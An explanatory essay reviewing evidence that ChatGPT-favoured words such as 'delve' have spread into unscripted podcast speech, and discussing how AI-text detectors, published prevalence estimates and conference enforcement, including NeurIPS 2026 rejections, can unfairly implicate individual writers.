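AI companies' logs cover only what people do while using a model. But someone who reads a lot of ChatGPT's prose may also start saying "delve" or "meticulous" without its help. This is hard to detect in written text, because such a word in a new article could come from the author's own vocabulary or from a model. Geng and Trotta noted early, in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, that authors whose abstracts sound like ChatGPT may have used it only for other texts and picked up its habits. The same uncertainty applies to *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), which looks for AI vocabulary in news writing.

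Unscripted speech is a better test of whether models have changed how people talk than prepared talks are, because a speaker giving a talk may be reading notes that ChatGPT wrote. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, compared more than 30,000 papers with 1,000 talks from machine-learning conferences and found that words such as "significant" had become more common in both abstracts and talks. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, found a similar rise in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. Fortune (2025), citing an earlier version of the research, put the increase for AI-favoured words at up to 51%. Neither study shows whether the speakers had absorbed the words or were reading them out.

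### Finding unscripted conversations

Yakura and colleagues have since added podcasts up to April 2026. They collected 1.4 million English episodes and kept those in which at least two people took turns speaking. This removed monologues but not scripted interviews, so they also trained a classifier to recognise spontaneous speech from the audio. Three people rated 399 episodes for spontaneity, listening for hesitations, repetitions, corrections and fillers such as "um". The classifier was correct about 90% of the time, and 824,634 episodes passed both filters.

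The researchers transcribed every episode with the same program rather than use YouTube's own transcripts, in which "um" suddenly became more common around May 2020, probably because YouTube changed its software. They also had a language model check the meaning of the tracked words, so that mentions of Taylor Swift and NASA's Swift telescope would not count as uses of the adjective "swift".

### Estimating speech without ChatGPT

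To find the words ChatGPT prefers, Yakura and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo polish or rephrase scientific abstracts. They gave each word a score:

score = ln[p(edited) / (1 − p(edited))] − ln[p(human) / (1 − p(human))]

where p is the fraction of texts that contain the word. A score of zero means that editing made no difference. "Delve" scored above 4, so the odds of finding it in a text were more than 50 times as high after editing.

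They then used a technique called synthetic control to estimate how often people would have said each word if ChatGPT had never come out. For "delve", they looked for other words whose frequency had changed similarly over the previous six years. They excluded words that the models strongly favoured or avoided, as well as the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", since a speaker who picks up "delve" may say "explore" less. From the 100 best matches, they calculated a weighted average that tracked "delve" as closely as possible up to November 2022, and used the average after that date as the forecast for "delve". "Arc" received a weight of 24%, "dose" 20%, "convey" 16%, "trauma" 12% and "Mars" 11%.

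The table shows how far the share of episodes containing "delve" was above or below this forecast, with 95% intervals.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22% to +63%) | −15% (−35% to +8%) |
| Education | +32% (−5% to +75%) | −11% (−40% to +31%) |
| Business | +31% (0% to +67%) | −30% (−50% to +3%) |
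| General sample | +9% (−15% to +32%) | −35% (−57% to −7%) |
| Sports | −7% (−40% to +41%) | −38% (−68% to +13%) |

The rise is clearest in science and technology podcasts. When Yakura and colleagues repeated the procedure for each of the 100 comparison words, none departed as far from its forecast as "delve". The evidence from other podcasts is weaker, and the interval for sports is too wide to rule out a substantial rise. Use of "delve" began to decline around mid-2024. By then the word had become notorious as a sign of AI writing, and ChatGPT's free version had moved to a model that used it less.

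After the release, use of 28 of the 36 highest-scoring words grew faster than forecast, clearly so for 13 of them, while use of two clearly grew more slowly than forecast. The average extra growth was about 7% a year, or 11% after 18 months. Yakura and colleagues also report a typical peak of about 50% above the forecast, but that figure uses each word's highest point, so it overstates the usual effect.

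Scripts could still explain part of the rise. If 10% of the remaining science and technology episodes were scripted and only those had changed, they would need to contain "delve" 5.4 times as often as forecast to produce the 44% rise. That is a large increase, but scientific abstracts have shown far larger ones. The classifier also processed only the middle of each episode, while the word counts seem to cover whole episodes, which lasted 54 minutes on average. An episode could therefore pass the filter even if the host read out a scripted introduction containing "delve".

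### A smaller study with mixed results

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22.1 million words from 17 conversational science and technology podcasts, mostly from 2019–2021 and 2023–2025. Of the 34 AI-associated words they looked for, 20 appeared in the transcripts. Fourteen of these had become more common and six less common.

| Word | Uses per million words, before | Uses per million words, after | Change | Statistically significant |
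|---|---|---|---|---|
| surpass | 1.5 | 3.5 | +141% | Yes |
| boast | 0.8 | 2.0 | +140% | Yes |
| delve | 2.9 | 4.3 | +47% | No |
| align | 18.8 | 25.6 | +37% | Yes |
| significant | 39.7 | 46.6 | +17% | Yes |
| realm | 22.3 | 18.3 | −18% | Yes |
| crucial | 19.1 | 14.4 | −25% | Yes |
| groundbreaking | 3.2 | 1.9 | −41% | No |

Use of the 20 words rose by about 23% on average, with limits on the influence of the most common ones. Use of synonyms for the AI-associated words, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve", rose by only about 3%, which could be chance.

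The increase for "delve" is close to the 44% that Yakura and colleagues found, but it comes from only about 31 uses before and 50 after, too few to rule out chance. The studies' results differ for "crucial" and "groundbreaking", which rose relative to their forecasts in the larger study. The difference may come partly from the method, since a word can become rarer and still be more common than forecast from its earlier trend.

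Anderson and colleagues took equal numbers of episodes from each podcast before and after ChatGPT's release, but the episodes differed in length. Lex Fridman's podcast made up 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one. His and his guests' speech habits therefore have more weight in the later period, which could shift the frequency of some words even if nobody changed how they talk.

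### Older trends, new topics and fashion

Many AI-associated words were already becoming more common before 2022. Yakura and colleagues' forecasts account for a steady trend, because the comparison words had followed the same trend. To check for an earlier acceleration, the researchers repeated the analysis with 28 false release dates, whose 18-month follow-up periods all ended before ChatGPT came out. On average, the 36 words showed almost no change at those dates. This is good evidence that something changed around ChatGPT's release, but it doesn't show what caused the change.

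Words can also become more common because people talk about different topics. Podcasters now talk more about aligning AI with human values, which may explain the rise of "align". Yakura and colleagues found that "gpu", "python" and "vector" also rose after 2022, although the models don't particularly favour them. Restricting the analysis to words the models strongly favour excludes most such cases.

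Changes in what people talk about can still distort the forecast by changing how often they use the comparison words. "Dose" probably became more common during the vaccination campaigns of 2021 and rarer afterwards. If the end of those campaigns reduced its frequency by 30%, the forecast for "delve" would be 6% or 7% too low, and the true rise would be about 35% instead of 44%. Yakura and colleagues still found a rise when they chose and weighted the comparison words in other ways, so no single comparison word is likely to account for all of it.

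Words also come into fashion without AI, and Anderson and colleagues give the example of "touch base", which spread from business in the mid-2000s. A fashion could easily explain the rise of one word, but it is less likely to explain why the words ChatGPT favours most rose most. The highest-scoring 1% of words had about twice as much extra growth as the highest-scoring 10%. A general move towards formal speech might produce the same pattern, since the scores come from edited scientific abstracts. In the smaller study, use of the synonyms stayed nearly flat, which counts against this explanation, although some of the synonyms are less formal than the words they match.

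Juzek, an author of that smaller study, warns in the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* that "causality is really hard to show". Anderson and colleagues want a study that follows the same speakers for years and records how much AI text each encounters.

### Picking up words from a chatbot

An experiment can at least show whether talking to a chatbot changes which words people choose. Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used a given word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 23% if the chatbot had used its synonym. Only 15 participants noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

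The researchers assigned the words at random, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. But the experiment measured the effect only minutes later, and people also copy human conversation partners. In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026), language learners talked with an AI or a human partner. The number of words they adopted did not differ significantly between the two types of partner after the analysis accounted for how many new words the partner used and how much the learner said.

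Effects on writing may fade quickly. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly allowed some of 211 students to use AI while studying and writing an essay. The share of text that a detector flagged was 22 percentage points higher for students with AI access. A week later, when all the students wrote without AI, the difference had disappeared. But one short session is very little exposure compared with years of chatbot use, and a detector could miss a slight change in vocabulary.

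### How borrowed words affect written estimates

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* points out that if AI vocabulary has entered speech, a paper can contain it without including text written by a model. Estimates that attribute every excess marker word to AI use would then be too high.

For example, Holzwarth and colleagues derived a lower bound of 25% for biomedical abstracts from the word "these", which 50% of them contained against a forecast of 33%. Suppose people have started using the word more themselves, so that 36% of abstracts would contain it without AI. The bound should then be

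(50 − 36) / (100 − 36) = 22%

If people had instead begun to avoid the word, so that only 30% of abstracts would contain it without AI, the bound should be 29%. Few people would avoid "these", but the same arithmetic applies to well-known marker words such as "delve".

Pooling many words makes the error larger. If 99% of papers contain a marker word and the forecast baseline is 95%, the estimated share of papers involving AI is 80%. But if people now use these words a tenth more often, and the uses are spread at random, the correct baseline is about 96.3% and the share is 73%.

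Measuring the AI frequency separately makes the estimate less sensitive to changes in people's own use. Saad and Ting's simplified calculation for 2025 astronomy papers gave a share of (2.6 − 1) / (3.6 − 1), or 61%. If people's own use has risen by a tenth, the share falls only to (2.6 − 1.1) / (3.6 − 1.1), or 60%.

The main reason to think models have had little effect on how people talk is that speech has changed much less than writing. In 2024, "delves" appeared in 28 times as many biomedical abstracts as forecast, while "delve" was at most moderately more common in podcasts. If scientists' own use of the word in writing had risen by 44%, as it did in speech on science podcasts, their picking it up from models would explain less than 2% of the excess in abstracts. Anderson and colleagues also attribute most of the rise in writing to direct use of AI, because a change in human language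 of that size and speed would be unprecedented.

This argument is stronger for rare words than for common ones. "These" was only about 1.5 times as common as forecast, so even a little borrowing could explain a noticeable part of its excess. Podcasts may also be a poor guide to scientific writing, where formal words fit more naturally and authors often read papers that AI has edited.

Holzwarth and colleagues say it is unclear whether copying or avoidance is stronger, and warn that a forecast from before ChatGPT becomes less reliable every year. In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray limited the effect of avoidance by choosing marker words that had kept rising after others became notorious. This choice doesn't solve the problem of copying, and could make it worse, because people may be more likely to pick up words they don't associate with AI.

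The error can also vary by word. In recent science and technology podcasts, "delve" seems to have fallen below its forecast, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above theirs. If the same is true of writing, a single correction for all marker words would raise the baseline for some words that people now avoid.

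## Protecting individuals when group estimates are published and used

A mistaken baseline makes a published share too high or too low, which usually harms no particular person. But it can harm an individual writer when someone uses the share, or the scores behind it, to judge that writer. Conferences, journals and universities are tempted to do this because many of them restrict AI writing and few writers disclose it.

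### From a share to a suspicion

Most methods for estimating a share can also give every text a score. If P and Q are the probabilities of a text's wording in human and AI writing, the chance that the text involves AI is

αQ / [(1 − α)P + αQ]

The estimated probability that a single review involves AI depends partly on what other reviewers did. Suppose a review's wording is five times as likely in AI writing as in human writing. If 10% of all reviews involve AI, the probability that this one does is 36%. If the share rises to 50%, the probability for the same review rises to 83%, although its author has done nothing differently. Pangram published labels for single texts alongside its ICLR 2026 estimate, and Saha and colleagues point out that the labels covered submitted papers as well as reviews.

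Publishing shares for a small group can also reveal whose work contains AI text. For example, a department might report AI text in the work of 30% of its 40 lecturers, and a month later, after one has left, in the work of 28.2% of the remaining 39. The count has fallen from 12 to 11, so anyone who knows who left can work out that this lecturer was one of the 12.

Even in a large group, a high share of AI use does not prove that a particular member used AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* covers 7,462 applications to an American master's program that banned AI writing. In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. If those shares are right, someone who assumes that every international applicant used AI will be wrong about 307 of every 1,000.

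A group's rate of AI use can count against its members even when a detector does not flag them. Suppose the office checks each applicant with a second detector that has an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. Among the applicants it does not flag, 31% of the international ones and 11% of the domestic ones would have used AI. Two honest applicants with the same clean result would face different levels of suspicion because of their nationality. The figures would change if the office grouped applicants by age, since younger ones used AI more.

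Suspicion can also harm applicants when no detector is used. The admissions office in the study did not screen essays for AI, but a typical AI user's chance of admission was about 3.5 percentage points lower after adjusting for the rest of the application. In an experiment, staff gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the analysis accounted for quality and GPTZero's classification. GPTZero classified about a third of the suspected essays as human-written. An applicant whom a reader wrongly suspects would never learn of it and so could not appeal.

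### Writers whom detectors misjudge

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known warning about false accusations. The researchers ran seven detectors on 91 essays for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written. All but two of the TOEFL essays were flagged by at least one detector.

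The likely reason was perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text's words are to a language model. AI text tends to be predictable, and so does the prose of someone with a limited vocabulary. The false-positive rate for the TOEFL essays fell to 12% when ChatGPT gave them more native-sounding words, and the rate for the American essays rose to 57% when ChatGPT simplified them. Students could therefore have lowered their risk of a false accusation by having AI revise their essays.

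The study was small, and most of its detectors relied on GPT-2. A review of medical education, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, found a similar gap across six experiments, with a median false-positive rate of 55.7% for non-native students and 3.2% for native speakers. But detectors differ so much that a median is a poor predictor of any one detector's false-positive rate.

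Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 open detectors on manuscripts that non-native academics had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT's release. Binoculars flagged almost none, Fast-DetectGPT 25% and RADAR 88%, while one of the simplest methods flagged all of them. After professional editors improved the English, Fast-DetectGPT's rate rose to 32%, but MAGE's fell from 17% to 8%. One author works for the editing company. The study included no native writers and no commercial detectors, so it shows how unreliable some detectors are on such manuscripts, but not whether they flag native writers' manuscripts less often.

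Results from other recent tests differ on whether detectors put non-native writers at a disadvantage. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, found no systematic bias in three kinds of detector for Czech. Learners' Czech was less predictable than native speakers', probably because language models assign low probability to grammatical mistakes. Their simplest detector wrongly flagged about 9% of learners' essays and 6% of native pupils' essays, a difference that could be chance, but it flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) likewise reports that detectors most often misjudge formal prose by native speakers and seldom flag dialect or learners' English.

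*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) addresses the complaint that detectors flag autistic people's writing more often. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. The survey can't show whether detectors' mistakes or teachers' own suspicions led to the accusations. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a test in which sixteen detectors labelled English learners' essays as AI more often, but suggests that such gaps come partly from the conditions under which a group usually writes, such as a formal register or a rigid template.

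The best commercial detectors seem to have improved a lot. In the admissions data, GPTZero flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT, and the researchers found no sign of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who took an English test. These results cover only one detector and one kind of essay, so an institution should still test its detector on older texts by its own writers.

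An institution should also check a detector's false positive rate for each group separately. According to Chicago Booth, Jabarian and Imas suggest that institutions set a cap on false positives, such as 0.5%, before comparing detectors. A detector can meet that cap overall while wrongly flagging 5% of the texts by a tenth of the writers, if it makes no mistakes about anyone else.

### When permitted help looks like a violation

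Many rules allow people to polish their own text with a model. Saha and colleagues tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews to see whether such rules are enforceable. GPTZero labelled 3.4% of polished human reviews as fully AI-generated, and Pangram labelled 3.1%. Kim and colleagues call such mistakes frequent, which overstates the rates for the commercial detectors, but even a 3% rate can produce many false accusations.

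Saha and colleagues calculate that a 3% false-positive rate would mean 2,250 wrongful accusations at NeurIPS 2025, which had over 75,000 reviews. That figure would be right only if every reviewer followed the rule and had a model polish the review. If a third of the reviews were polished this way, and the rest were either entirely human or real violations, Pangram's error rate would lead to about 775 wrongful accusations.

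The risk also depends on which model polished the review. Pangram wrongly labelled 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5, but 5.3% of those polished by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reviewers who try to protect themselves can increase their risk. When Saha and colleagues put polished reviews through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors, GPTZero's error rate rose from 3% to 66%.

The risk of a false label matters most to people who write in a second language, because they have more reason to ask for help. Translating a review with a model raised that risk in much the same way as polishing did. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses an experiment in which a detector classified nearly all of a set of letters as human-written, but flagged 75% to 85% of them after ChatGPT polished them.

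High estimates for some countries, such as those for biomedical papers from South Korea and China, may therefore reflect language help that journals allow. They can still harm researchers there if editors respond by checking those papers more often. Suppose 5% of papers from each of two countries break a journal's rules, and the journal checks half of the papers from one country and a tenth from the other. It will find five times as many violations per submitted paper from the first country, which will seem to justify the extra checks. Grouping researchers by country can also misrepresent their language background. Du and Koga warn that an American affiliation is a poor sign that a researcher is a native English speaker, since many researchers in the United States grew up or trained elsewhere.

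### The rejections at NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view. For 2026, it required authors to write these papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing or similar changes. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes how the chairs enforced the rule.

They had Pangram divide each paper into passages, and scored the paper by the percentage of passages it flagged. With passages of about 300 words, 28.2% of the 969 submissions scored 100%, compared with 8.2% the year before. As a null test, the chairs ran Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference on similar subjects, and none scored even 50%. They then switched to passages of about 100 words, which lowers the risk that a few AI sentences will condemn a long stretch of human text, and applied these thresholds:

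| Score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several papers alone | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors declared no AI use, or made no declaration | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Asked for evidence | 123 |

The 178 rejected papers made up 18.4% of submissions, and their authors normally could not appeal. For the other 123 papers, authors had until 15 June to show how their paper had developed, preferably with an online version history from before and after they used AI. NeurIPS published its statement before that deadline, so the statement does not include the number who succeeded.

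The chairs argue that authors should bear the burden of proof, because reviewers cannot tell responsible AI use from careless use. They tested Pangram on passages from ten older papers, and it flagged none of the versions that a model had edited in permitted ways. But zero errors in ten passages is compatible with an error rate of up to 26% for any one kind of editing.

The 3.1% error rate for polished reviews comes from a much larger test, and Saha and colleagues explain why it need not contradict the rejections. Their reviews were each about as long as one of Pangram's usual passages. If errors on different passages are independent, the chance that Pangram flags at least half of a polished 20-passage paper is less than one in a billion. If the errors all come from the author's style, Pangram could flag nearly every passage by that author. In the extreme case, 3.1% of polished papers would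 score close to 100%, or about 22 wrongful rejections among 700 such papers. The true risk is probably much closer to the one-in-a-billion figure, but nobody has measured how strongly such errors cluster.

Clustering is the main weakness in the second row of the table. If an author's style triggers the detector, it will probably flag that author's other papers too, so a second flagged paper adds much less evidence than it seems to. The problem in the third row is that an author who truthfully declares no AI use faces a lower threshold than one who admits to some, although a false declaration is a good reason for suspicion. Most of the rejected papers probably did break the rule, given their high scores, but an innocent author with a score above 90% had less chance to respond than one with a score of 85%.

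### Asking people without learning their answers

A survey can measure AI use without judging anyone's prose, but people who broke a rule may lie. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a way to protect them, called randomised response. Each person privately uses a chance device, such as a spinner, to choose between two statements:

- "I used AI" (with a probability of 75%)
- "I did not use AI" (with a probability of 25%)

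The person then answers "yes" if the chosen statement is true and "no" if it is false, without revealing which one it was. A "yes" can therefore come from someone who used AI or from someone who didn't. If α is the share who used AI,

fraction of "yes" = 0.75 × α + 0.25 × (1 − α)

and so

α = (fraction of "yes" − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25)

If 40% say "yes", the share is (0.40 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25), or 30%. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction with a detection rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 25%. Here the survey designer chooses both rates, so nobody has to estimate them.

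The protection costs precision. With 1,000 people, the standard error is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000) / 0.50 = 3.1 percentage points

while a direct question that everyone answered truthfully would give 1.4 points. Matching that precision would take more than four and a half times as many people. The price is worth paying if many would otherwise lie. If a third of the users denied it when asked directly, the direct survey would report 20% instead of 30%, however many people took part.

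An answer still reveals a little about the person who gives it. If 30% of respondents have used AI, someone who says "yes" has a 56% chance of having used it, and someone who says "no" has a 13% chance. Using the direct statement 60% of the time would hide more, but it would raise the standard error to 7.9 points.

Respondents also have to follow the instructions. If a tenth of them distrust the procedure and say "no" whatever the instructions, the "yes" answers fall from 40% to 36% and the estimate falls to 22%. ICML gave its reviewers an ordinary anonymous survey. Randomised response might have led more of them to admit breaking the rules, but only if they had understood and trusted it.

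### Limiting what gets published

A minimum group size is the easiest safeguard to apply. It stops a publisher from reporting a share for three people, and readers can understand the rule. But it doesn't protect a lecturer who leaves between two reports, because the groups with and without the lecturer could both meet a minimum of 30, and someone could compare their results. It also fails when everyone in a group has the same answer, since a share of 100% exposes every member, however large the group. A high minimum can also hide problems in small fields or languages.

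Adding random noise to the counts deals with the lecturer's case. Differential privacy makes this protection precise by limiting how much changing one person's data can alter the probability of any published result. The limit is a fixed factor, usually written e^ε. Warner's survey meets this standard with a factor of 3, because someone who used AI is three times as likely to say "yes" as someone who didn't.

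An organisation that already holds everyone's data can provide the same factor of 3 with much less noise, because it adds noise once to the total instead of to every answer. For a simple count, the standard deviation of the noise is about 1.3 people. In a group of 1,000, that is 0.13 percentage points, compared with the survey's standard error of 3.1 points. But in a group of 40, it is 3.2 points. This method also requires everyone to trust the organisation with their data. Each further release about the same people weakens the protection, so two releases could together allow a factor of 9.

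Neither safeguard does much for public texts such as the reviews at ICLR, because anyone can run a detector on them, whatever group size or amount of noise a researcher chooses. The safeguards also don't stop readers from holding an accurate share of 69.3% against every member of a large group.

Withholding the scores of single texts at least avoids giving people a list of suspects. Saad and Ting report shares for astronomy and describe them as a property of the population, not a verdict on any one paper. Their method doesn't require deciding which of the papers without a declaration involved AI. But withholding scores also prevents outsiders from checking them. Baumann and colleagues could compare Pangram's labels with authors' accusations only because Pangram had published the labels. Sharing scores with researchers who agree not to identify anyone would still allow most of this checking.

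### Evidence before a sanction

An organisation can also state in advance what it will use an estimate for. The NeurIPS chairs first ran Pangram to see whether authors were largely following the rule, and then used its scores to reject papers. The rules had warned authors that violations could lead to rejection, but measuring a problem and punishing people for it require different error rates. Stating a purpose would have required the chairs to settle on the standard of proof before they saw the results. But organisers who promised never to act on individual results would have to ignore blatant violations, and people would have to trust them to keep the promise.

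The stronger protection is to require separate evidence before any sanction. According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, ICLR uses detectors on papers only to decide which ones need a closer look. ICLR treats false claims and invented references as violations whether or not a model produced them. ICML's hidden phrases also provided evidence that did not depend on writing style.

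Editors can talk to a paper's authors. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports in *AI代写论文露馅？顶刊主编一问，作者啥都答不上来* that Nihar Shah, an editor of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, tried this in August 2026 with ten papers that were due for rejection without review. He met authors from seven of the papers, and those from three could not answer basic questions, such as what a symbol meant or which part of the paper supported a claim in the abstract. The journal rejected all ten. Such an interview tests whether authors understand their own work, so the editor doesn't need to prove that they used AI. But it takes a lot of time, and a nervous author speaking a second language may do badly. Shah also chose papers that already looked weak, so the results are weak evidence about submissions in general.

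The main objection to so much caution is that estimates don't deter anyone if nobody acts on them. Munger (2026), a journal editor, writes in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad* that in two months he received three papers to review that he considers largely or substantially AI-generated. Each journal required authors to disclose AI use, and none had done so fully. When he told the editors, they said he could raise it in his review but they would do nothing else. Munger says he can recognise AI writing himself, but the admissions staff were wrong about a third of the time when checked against GPTZero's verdicts, which suggests that editors shouldn't reject a paper on such a judgment alone. They can still do what his title proposes and reject a paper for being bad, since that doesn't require establishing who or what wrote it.

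Rules can also change behaviour even when organisers catch few violations. Among the reviewers ICML randomly assigned to a rule, the detector flagged fewer reviews under the no-AI rule than under the limited-AI rule, although the organisers caught fewer than one in twenty of all reviewers under the no-AI rule. Those reviewers knew they risked losing their own papers, so the result doesn't show that a rule without sanctions would work.

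Random audits could give every author some risk of being checked without scoring anyone's prose. If a conference chose 5% of papers at random and interviewed their authors, someone with three submissions would have a 14% chance of an interview. A track the size of the NeurIPS one would need about 48 interviews. An author's country and style would not affect the choice, and a high estimated share could justify more audits without making any particular author a suspect.
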